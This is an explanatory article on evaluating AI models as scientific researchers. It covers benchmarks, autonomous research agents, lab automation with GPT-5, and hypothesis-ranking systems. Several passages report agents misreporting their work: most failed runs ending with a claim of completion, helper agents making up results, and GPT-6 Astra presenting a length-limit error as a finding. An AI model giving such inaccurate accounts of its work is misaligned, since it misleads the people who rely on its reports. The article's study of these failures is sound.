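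A chemist deciding which tasks to give GPT-5 would learn more from its separate scores on retrosynthesis and NMR than from its average score across all of chemistry.

### Why high scores may not carry over to research

The people who write a benchmark have already decided which questions are worth asking and gathered the information needed to answer them. Models may be much worse at that part of the work. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, on open-ended research problems. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The assessment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, adds that the model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not reveal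 this weakness, because the exam doesn't require judging whether an idea is new.

Benchmark questions are known to have answers, whereas a researcher may spend a year looking for an effect that doesn't exist. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models that are good at explaining what research has found are not reliably good at predicting what it will find.

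Most scoring rules treat a wrong answer the same as no answer. A model that gets 75 out of 100 questions right and declines to answer the rest therefore gets the same mark as one that gets 75 right and gives confident wrong answers to the other 25. In a laboratory, the second model could send a chemist after 25 false leads. If each took a week to rule out, that would be about half a year's work.

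Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* that earlier tests left out experimental design because wet-lab work is so expensive. In their benchmark, SciGym, models experiment on simulated biological systems, which requires only computing time. Other benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, consist of questions about practical laboratory problems, but a randomised trial is needed to show whether the models' answers help people in the lab.

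### A chain of 20 steps

Research usually requires many steps in a row, and small error rates add up. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A model that scores 95% on a test of single steps would therefore complete only about 36% of such projects. To complete 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

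Checking for errors changes this a great deal. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects correct work, and the model then gets one more try with the same 95% chance of success. The chance of getting a step right becomes

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.993

and the chance of completing the project rises to about 86%. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the figure is about 59%.

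The benefit of checking a model's answer depends on what does the checking. Song and colleagues found that the best models from four companies often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a second model may approve the first one's mistake. Verifying a formal proof with a computer program or measuring what a reaction produced avoids this problem, because neither check relies on a model's judgment.

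The assumption that steps are independent can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that fails every step in 5% of projects and no steps in the rest would still average 95% per step, but it would complete 95% of its projects.

The failed retrosynthesis routes are an example of the chain problem. Each route had to pass checks on its molecules and reactions, and GPT-5 tended to propose longer routes than most of the other models, which gave it more chances to fail. It also wrote more invalid molecules than GPT-4o, an older model that did best on this project. Song and colleagues note that GPT-5 has trouble writing valid molecules only in the context of a route, so a test of single steps would have missed the problem. Finding such failures requires tests in which an agent does the connected work itself, and these now exist on a large scale. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) covers agents'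 results on more than 2,400 research problems.

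## Can AI agents carry out a whole research project?

A whole research project requires decisions that a benchmark question leaves out, such as which approach to try, what evidence would settle the matter, and when to give up and start again. Evaluators have judged agents' projects by scoring the result with a computer program, having anonymous reviewers assess the paper as they would any other, or having experts who already know the answer grade it. Each method has a serious weakness, and the results range from outright rejection to more apparent discoveries than two researchers had time to read.

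### Automatic scores

In AstaBench's hardest tasks, an agent receives a research idea and must produce working code and a written report. In August 2025, the best agent from Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, often got 60% to 70% of the steps right but completed only 3% of the tasks perfectly. These figures are compatible because an agent with a 65% chance of getting each of eight independent steps right would get all eight right about 3% of the time (0.65⁸ ≈ 0.03).

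Scores for end-to-end work had risen by April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 10.2 points, or 17%, which implies scores of about 70% and 60%. These scores give credit for partial progress, so they don't show how many tasks the agents finished. GPT-5.5 led on coding and data analysis but did less well on complete projects. A Claude model marks the work, which may favour Claude. Ai2 also had to replace its earlier marking model. The new one penalised invented results and placeholder code more reliably, so the old one had presumably missed some.

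Agents are also unreliable at reporting whether they have finished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best agents finished 20. In one set-up, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

Automatic scoring is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it requires a definition of success in advance. That works when the goal is to make a program faster or a prediction more accurate, because the agent can keep changing its code and checking the score. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that ScientistTwo, a Google system for problems of this kind, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers. The average cost was about $3,800 for the 33 that Google analysed. Each problem came with a dataset and a scoring program. Scientists often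 have neither and have to work out what would count as an answer.

### Peer review as a test

Peer review can be used to assess open-ended research. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, AI Scientist-v2, for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted to the main programme of ACL, a language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

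Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider such acceptances weak evidence. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

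Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Suppose a mediocre paper has a 30% chance of acceptance. With three submissions, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

and with ten it is about 97%. Sakana's result is easier to interpret than most because the number submitted is known. But one acceptance out of three is too few to tell a good system from a lucky one.

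### Grading by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a third method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's attempt. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about "personas", and examined how character traits are structured inside a language model and how far developers can control them. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. It examined how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data the model was given to learn from, as might happen when a hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient.

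Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, an agent program that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 of model credits, rented processors for experiments, its own computer and full access to the web. It could start other agents to share the work and could send drafts to AI reviewers. The deadline was five days, which the team extended to six. The team also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no scientific help.

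The original authors rejected both papers. The personas paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could.

The engineering went much better. The agents read widely, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced code to reproduce every result. Before seeing any results, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them. The agents didn't invent positive results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went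 against them. The main agents also caught five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misreported something.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They tested ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers pointed out a flaw in the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
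- They didn't back out of dead ends. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried another, though it had more than 100 hours left.
- They used their resources badly. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which at NeurIPS would have meant rejection without review.

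The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders considered most serious, but listed them among a lot of minor ones. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, however, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdict. These results don't show whether models that can't produce good research can recognise it.

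The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It found and used a real dataset with the kind of mismatch being studied, whereas the first agent had almost always created the mismatch artificially. Otherwise it failed in similar ways, such as running underpowered experiments and contributing nothing new.

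The evaluation covered only two papers, both in machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had their own preferred solutions, and were also co-authors of the evaluation. The team acknowledges that its members include Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI could slow science, and that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could easily move a grade by a point, but they are less likely to account for the finding that a paper rests on hand-picked data and exceeds the page limit.

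A more important gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took months, and a good doctoral student with less than a week might also have produced a paper that scored 2 out of 6. The design required a paper, so an agent with no good result couldn't report that and stop. The test therefore shows that these agents couldn't replace the authors' months of work, but it didn't test whether the authors would have finished sooner if an agent had run experiments for them. That seems likely, given how well the engineering went.

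### A swarm and its backlog

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, let the agents choose their own problems. In September 2026 they described giving swarms (large groups) of agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and the instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Every result had to pass a review by an agent with no memory of the work. Most of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer than the models in the shadow evaluations. The researchers paid $800 a month for subscriptions, but the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at the usual price per word.

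Within weeks the agents had produced enough for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, nine were covered by a single long summary and 14 existed only as notes. Physicists often treat a small system as if it exchanged energy with an infinitely large heat reservoir, and one draft examines how large a real reservoir must be for this to work. Earlier results guaranteed that a size proportional to *N*² was enough, where *N* is the size of the system. According to the draft, the true threshold for certain systems with two phases grows as *N*^1.5. With *N* at 10,000, that would reduce the required size from the order of 100 million to the order of one million. Other drafts claim to settle published conjectures, but Gusev and Bernal Neira judge most of the output to be solid work of ordinary importance.

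It is still unclear how much of it is right. The two researchers had read part of the material and found no major scientific error. Some of the results also have proofs that passed Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. But Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, and the researchers had not yet compared the two. They had also not finished checking whether the results are new or useful.

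The agents did correct some of their own serious mistakes. One group announced certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation test problems, meaning that each bound came with a file that lets a separate program confirm it. A later agent found that this program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the program and ended up with 203 certified bounds. This is good evidence that agents' reviews catch some errors, but the first claim had also been through the agents' checks, so errors can get past them.

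Finding no errors in a sample of papers also doesn't rule out many errors in the rest. If someone checked ten papers chosen at random and found nothing wrong, a quarter of the rest could still be flawed, because at that error rate about 6% of such samples would contain no flawed papers. Reviewers also miss errors in the papers they check. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, since models share many mistakes. In one test, a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

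Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work, to check the backlog that the agents produced in a few weeks. This allows three working days each for 45 potential papers and eight further proposals for experiments. They think the true figure is more likely higher than lower.

Agents could speed up research even with a backlog of unchecked papers. If checking a paper takes three days, one person could check about 80 in a working year of 240 days; if it takes ten days, they could check 24. Researchers in these fields typically publish a few papers a year, mostly with co-authors. A researcher who did nothing but check the agents' papers would therefore release more results than before if most of the papers are correct and worth having, but would spend most of the year on unusable papers if most are wrong, already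 known or trivial. The number of drafts doesn't show which is the case, so checking a random sample would be more informative than generating another 45.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

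One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows why 65% can be less useful than it sounds. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the report might have believed it, and finding the mistake requires checking the raw runs.

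The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

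These weaknesses resemble the ones in the shadow evaluations, though the models are several versions newer. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the average down, so the scores understate how much of the work models can do. Performance is also improving. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to analyse a dataset and write a publishable article about it. The trial's forecast put the chance of a model managing this, after two rounds of comments from staff, at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the end of 2028.

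### Building theories

Unlike the tests described so far, *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) had people and models do the same work under the same conditions, though only for one part of a research project. Li and colleagues asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students to predict which features of an academic paper are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality, and to propose a theory that explains why. The features included the authors' estimated gender and ethnicity and whether the journal was in social science. Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns in a large set of real papers, with 1 for a perfect prediction, about 0 for random guessing and −1 for a completely reversed prediction.

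| Prediction task | People, average | Models, average | People, combined | Models, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, race | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Single features, gender | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of features, race | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Pairs of features, gender | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The average model did at least as well as the average person, and about three times as well at predicting how pairs of features affect discussion of race. But combining many people's predictions helped more than combining the models', because people made more varied mistakes, which partly cancelled out. The combined human prediction was clearly better than the models' for the effects of single features on discussion of race. On the other tasks, the differences between the two could be due to chance.

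Raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories. These were longer and had more parts, typically about seven causal links compared with five in people's theories. An AI rater gave higher scores to theories with more links, but more complex theories did not predict the data any better. When peer review is used to test AI research, reviewers may likewise reward an elaborate argument that is no more accurate than a simple one.

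After seeing the real patterns, the models rewrote their theories more than people did, but by about the same amount whether their predictions had been good or bad. People changed their theories more when their predictions had been worse. An agent that doesn't take into account how wrong it was might well abandon a good idea or keep a bad one, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

The comparison has limits. The participants spent an average of 2.7 hours on the survey and had no reward for accuracy, so some may not have tried very hard. Li and colleagues also supplied the question, the features and a fixed format for the theories. This setup probably suits language models better than people, and it did not require choosing what to study.

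### Why the results differ

These findings can all be true because the tests used different tasks, quality standards and models.

The clearest evidence that results depend on the task comes from Claude Opus 4.8. Experts rejected both of the papers it wrote for the shadow evaluations. ScientistTwo uses the same model for its coding and experiments, and nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted ones. Google ran that evaluation itself, and the systems built around the model are different. But ScientistTwo's problems came with a program that scored each attempt, so the system could detect when an approach wasn't working. The Purdue swarms also had an advantage over the agents in the shadow evaluations, because they could choose from a whole field, drop any problem that proved too hard and still have plenty to report. Human researchers do this too, but it doesn't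 help someone who needs one particular question answered.

The required quality varied just as much. Gusev and Bernal Neira claim only that their agents' output deserves review, while the graders of the shadow evaluations asked whether the work belonged at a top conference. Epoch wanted work it could use without correction. A draft that meets 82% of Epoch's criteria fails that test, but it could still save an employee a lot of time if the remaining faults are easy to find and fix. If they are as hard to find as Astra's answer limit, the employee may have to repeat most of the analysis.

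Models also improve quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks from real research workflows, Gusev and Bernal Neira list Opus 4.8 at 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 22%. By November, models from three companies had scored above 60%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The August failures are therefore weak evidence about the agents available now. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Terminal-Bench-Science tests work with a known goal, so even a perfect score would not show whether agents have become better at abandoning a bad idea. Epoch's November results suggest that this ability is improving more slowly than their technical skill.

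Almost all of this work took place on computers, where an agent can run an experiment as soon as it has written the code. The Purdue agents also worked on catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, but there they could only make suggestions. They screened more than 30 research directions and drew up eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Nobody had run any of the experiments when Gusev and Bernal Neira published their account.

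## What is shown when a model runs laboratory equipment?

A model connected to laboratory equipment can test its own ideas instead of leaving them for people to try. But a single video or paper about such a system can blur three claims that need different evidence:

- The model operated the instruments. The right liquids in the right wells are enough to show this.
- It improved a measured quantity, such as the yield of a reaction. This takes a baseline from the same laboratory under the same conditions.
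- It found something new. The finding has to be absent from the literature, and other laboratories have to reproduce it.

### Coscientist and two known reactions

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, connected GPT-4 to a web search, a Python interpreter, equipment manuals and a liquid handler, which is a robot that moves small measured volumes between the wells of a plastic plate. They called the system Coscientist. In its main test, they asked it to carry out the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two reactions in which a palladium catalyst joins carbon-based molecules. It went through these steps:

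1. It searched the web for the conditions and proportions that each reaction needs. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia.
2. It chose ingredients from a plate of stock solutions, which included two catalysts, two bases and several possible starting materials. Its choices varied between runs, but it never picked a starting material that belonged to the other reaction.
3. It calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot.
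4. The program used a wrong command name for the heater-shaker, a device that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist looked up the manual and corrected the program, which then ran.
5. Chemical analysis of the mixtures showed that both target products had formed.

People moved the plates by hand and had stocked them with suitable chemicals, but they made no decisions during the run.

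Coscientist is good evidence that GPT-4 could operate instruments. It was new for a general-purpose model to turn a short request in plain English into a working experiment and repair its own code along the way. But both couplings are standard reactions, and the Suzuki product, biphenyl, is a well-known compound. Robots had also optimised Suzuki couplings before, including in a 2022 closed-loop study, where software chose each round of tests from the results of the last. Coscientist is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could improve on what chemists already did.

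### A better cloning protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes closed-loop experiments with GPT-5 that aimed to improve molecular cloning. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. Biologists clone a gene by joining it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and getting bacteria to take up the plasmid and copy it. The baseline was HiFi, a commercial kit that joins DNA in one tube at one temperature. The team counted the correct clones produced from a fixed amount of DNA.

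In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction, scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt. They ran 44 reactions in total. In a separate round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best joining reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the kit, and the best transfer method was 36 times as efficient as the usual one. Together they produced 79 times as many clones.

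So most of the gain came from the simpler change. GPT-5 suggested spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and resuspending them before adding the DNA. Biologists usually avoid such handling because the cells are fragile, although OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier method concentrates the cells at another stage.

The change to the joining reaction was smaller but more inventive. GPT-5 added two proteins: gp32, which untangles loose DNA ends, and RecA, which helps matching ends pair up. Either protein alone made the reaction less efficient than the kit, so testing one ingredient at a time would have ruled out both. OpenAI knows of no established method that uses the two together, though researchers had studied the combination and a patent mentions something similar. A different additive already gives about a 2.5-fold gain, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new reaction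 to replace the kit for most purposes.

The first screen measured each reaction only once, so the highest of the 44 noisy results was likely partly luck. When the team retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank. The final figures come from three repeats each, so the 79-fold gain is probably real for this gene, this plasmid and these cells, but the report includes no replication by an outside laboratory. The comparison was also uneven because GPT-5 could use several steps and temperatures, while the kit's main attraction is that it needs only one of each.

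Nobody gave an expert or a search algorithm the same 57 tests. In *This OpenAI Wet-Lab Blog is Actually Pretty Good*, the biology writer Niko McCarty (2025) agrees with critics that a person could have done the work, but defends it because he thinks faster experiments are among the best ways to speed up biotechnology.

Scientists did all the laboratory work for these results. In a separate test, a robot carried out the best joining reaction from the first round and got a 2.1-fold gain, close to the 2.4-fold gain that people got. This was enough to show that the new reaction worked better than the kit, but with both, the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

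### Cheaper proteins without cells

Two months later, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in cell-free protein synthesis in which robots did most of the handling. This method makes proteins in a lysate, the contents of broken-up cells, instead of in living cells. Researchers add DNA encoding the protein, plus salts, amino acids, energy sources and other reagents. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports making a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the lowest published figure of $698.

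GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected designs that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots in Boston then prepared the plates and measured the fluorescence, and the results went back to the model. Six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, and the project took six months. Only two plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

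Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the materials and loaded the machines. They also changed several stock solutions after GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures were giving very different results. Before the fourth round, they introduced a new plasmid and a better lysate, and in that round GPT-5 also got internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the $698 recipe. Performance then jumped, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much the model contributed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that the record took three rounds once GPT-5 had the tools and papers. It lists the staff's work under limitations, as "protocol improvements and reagent handling".

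The paper's own figures suggest that much of the saving didn't come from GPT-5's choice of reagents. A litre of the published mixture cost $1,676, of which $143 was for reagents and the rest for lysate and DNA. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre cost

3.04 × $422 ≈ $1,283

including about $79 for reagents. Of the $393 saved per litre, roughly $330 therefore came from using less lysate and DNA. The laboratory's standard protocol fixed both amounts, at 25% lysate instead of 30% and a little over half as much DNA. The remainder of the 40% reduction came from a yield 27% higher than the published one. Getting more protein from less lysate is a real achievement, but GPT-5's recipe, the new plasmid and the better lysate may all have contributed.

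GPT-5 had already suggested cheaper building blocks for RNA, along with ribose and potassium phosphate, before it saw the competing paper. All of these were important to the published recipe.

### The trouble with baselines

Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the earlier paper without making that recipe in their own laboratory, and yields in this field vary too much between laboratories for the comparison to be safe. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) handled this problem better in the earlier paper, *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, by making nine older recipes with their own lysate before starting their search. A recipe with a published yield of 4.0 grams per litre produced 1.0, and one published at 0.7 produced 1.1. Some of the recipes were meant for other bacterial strains, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the gap between 2.39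 grams per litre in one laboratory and 3.04 in another is small by comparison. Adding the published recipe to a few wells on Ginkgo's plates would have shown how much of that gap was due to the new mixtures.

A weak baseline can make a large gain uninformative. *Large scale active-learning-guided exploration for in vitro protein production optimization* (Borkowski, Koch and colleagues, 2020) reports a 34-fold increase in the protein yield of a cell-free system, achieved with conventional machine learning. When Olsen and colleagues made the optimized recipe in their laboratory, it produced 0.72 grams per litre, less than the 1.11 from a much older standard recipe. The optimized recipe may have suited its original lysate better, but the 34-fold figure mainly reflects how badly the starting mixture worked with that lysate. Similarly, *A versatile active learning workflow for optimization of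 genetic and metabolic networks* reports a yield up to 20 times that of a standard mixture after only 200 tests.

| Search | Who or what chose the mixtures | Mixtures tested | Main gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkowski and colleagues | Machine learning | 1,017 | 34-fold higher yield | Starting mixture, same laboratory |
| *A versatile active learning workflow* | Machine learning | 200 | Up to 20-fold higher yield | Standard mixture, same laboratory |
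| Olsen and colleagues | Statistical design, machine learning and experts | 1,231 | 99% lower reagent cost | Standard recipe, same laboratory |
| Smith and colleagues | GPT-5 | 29,527 | 40% lower total cost | Published figure, another laboratory |

A 40% gain over a strong recipe may be harder to achieve than a 34-fold gain over a poor one, so the sizes of these gains are weak evidence of which method searches best. The number of tests also affects the comparison, and GPT-5 had about 24 times as many as Olsen and colleagues, whose search took roughly 175 hours of laboratory work. Smith and colleagues believe that the scale and speed of their work would have been impossible without a laboratory directed by a language model. But the robots would have filled the wells just as quickly with mixtures chosen by a conventional algorithm, and Borkowski and colleagues were already using a similar dispensing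 robot in 2020.

Even so, Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The improved mixture is now on sale, so other laboratories can check it. It may not work equally well for every protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, they could detect nine. Olsen and colleagues' recipe has been tested more widely. It has made more than 20 proteins and worked at three sites that each prepared their own lysate and reagents.

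### A fair comparison

The reported results of the two GPT-5 experiments include no comparison with experts or a search algorithm. A fair test would give GPT-5, a team of experts and a standard search algorithm the same robots, materials, background papers and number of reactions. Every plate would include the best published recipe. Another laboratory would then make the winning recipes without knowing who or what had chosen them.

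Researchers have run cheaper comparisons on computers, using experiments whose results are already known. Boiko and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty attempts to find high-yielding conditions in a complete table of Suzuki reactions. It did better than Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. GPT-4's choices also improved from one attempt to the next, which suggests that it was using the earlier results.

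Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found the opposite on problems involving genes and molecular properties, where conventional methods consistently beat language models. When the researchers shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the tests, the models did no worse, apparently because they were relying on prior knowledge rather than the experimental results. The same check would be valuable in a live closed-loop experiment, because a mixture can improve over several rounds without the model learning from them, especially if people are also improving the lysate.

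The largest comparison, *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), comes from the drug company Genentech. It tested methods of choosing genes for CRISPR screens, in which biologists alter many genes to find the ones that affect some property of a cell. Each method chose 100 genes a round for ten rounds on each of 20 past screens. The team's own hybrid beat conventional algorithms, language models alone and a specialised model alone. In the hybrid, a language model chose the genes for the first three rounds, and the specialised model, trained on 1,349 earlier screens, chose the rest. After testing about 5% of the genes, the hybrid had found 27.7% of those that affected the property, 5.67 times as many as expected from random choice. The language models may have seen published results of the test screens in training.

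These results make sense together if a general-purpose model is most useful at the start, when it can draw on the literature and there are few results to learn from. Boiko and colleagues' comparison ended after 20 attempts, which would favour GPT-4. By its last round at Ginkgo, GPT-5 had data on about 20,000 mixtures. By then, a conventional algorithm would probably have been competitive and may have been the better choice.

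### Which experiments can a model run?

Connecting a model to instruments is getting easier. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which Fortune (2026) describes as the company's first move into AI for physical equipment. Laboratory devices tend to have their own software, and specialists can take weeks or months to make several work together. The standard gives each device a driver with simple shared commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, and a description of its abilities and safety limits. An agent can then use a device it has never encountered. Anthropic says this takes hours or minutes.

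Anthropic's partners have used the standard mostly for routine work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had an agent coordinate a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to measure the effects of a substance at different doses, and the experiments ran about three times faster than before. The quantum computing company QuEra used an agent to develop a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. These examples show that models can operate many kinds of instruments and may save a lot of set-up time. Anthropic does not report any new scientific findings from these tasks, or how well ordinary automation would have done them.

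Physical faults are still a problem because a model may mistake them for software bugs. At Genentech, foam in protein samples caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the code was not at fault. Coscientist had a similar problem in 2023, when its code ran successfully at a remote laboratory but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Anthropic's standard also doesn't work with devices that have no programming interface.

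The easiest experiments to automate use small volumes of liquid in standard plates and give a quick, clear reading. The fluorescent protein experiment met these conditions, and cloning came close, with results in a day or two. Even then, results at the scale the robots use may differ from results at the scale that matters. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes, which people tested by hand, but only 0.29 in the small wells that the robots used for screening, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Screening only in small wells could therefore miss the mixture that works best in tubes.

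Outside such tasks, automation is limited. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, said that the experiments robots can do are "mostly some chemistry" and that work with animals is much harder (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, although Ginkgo now sells runs of standard experiments from $39. More robots would help with experiments that repeat the same steps many times, but would do little to shorten an animal study that has to run for months.

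## Have AI-proposed hypotheses held up in the laboratory and the clinic?

In GPT-5's closed-loop experiments, people or robots could find out within days whether a suggestion worked. A hypothesis about the cause or treatment of a disease takes far longer to settle. It usually has to pass through six stages:

1. Proposal: a person or a model suggests it.
2. Selection: researchers pick it from the many ideas they could test.
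3. Cells: experiments on cells or lab-grown tissue support it.
4. Replication: another laboratory gets the same result.
5. Animals: it holds up in a living body.
6. Patients: it helps people in clinical trials.

Many treatments that work in cells fail in animals or patients, so news that an AI has found a treatment means little unless we know what stage of testing the treatment has reached. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Both run on general-purpose models, and both have proposed drugs that had the intended effect in cells. No trial has yet shown that any of these proposed treatments helps patients.

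### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0. After a scientist enters a research goal, one agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts. A second reviews each hypothesis by splitting it into assumptions and checking them against published work. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs. Others group similar ideas, combine or simplify the leading ones, and pass on recurring criticisms so that the agents can avoid the same flaws in the next round.

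The tournament ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, as in chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one. On the usual scale, a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system ran longer. But a Gemini agent picks the winners, so the rise shows only that Gemini rated the later hypotheses higher.

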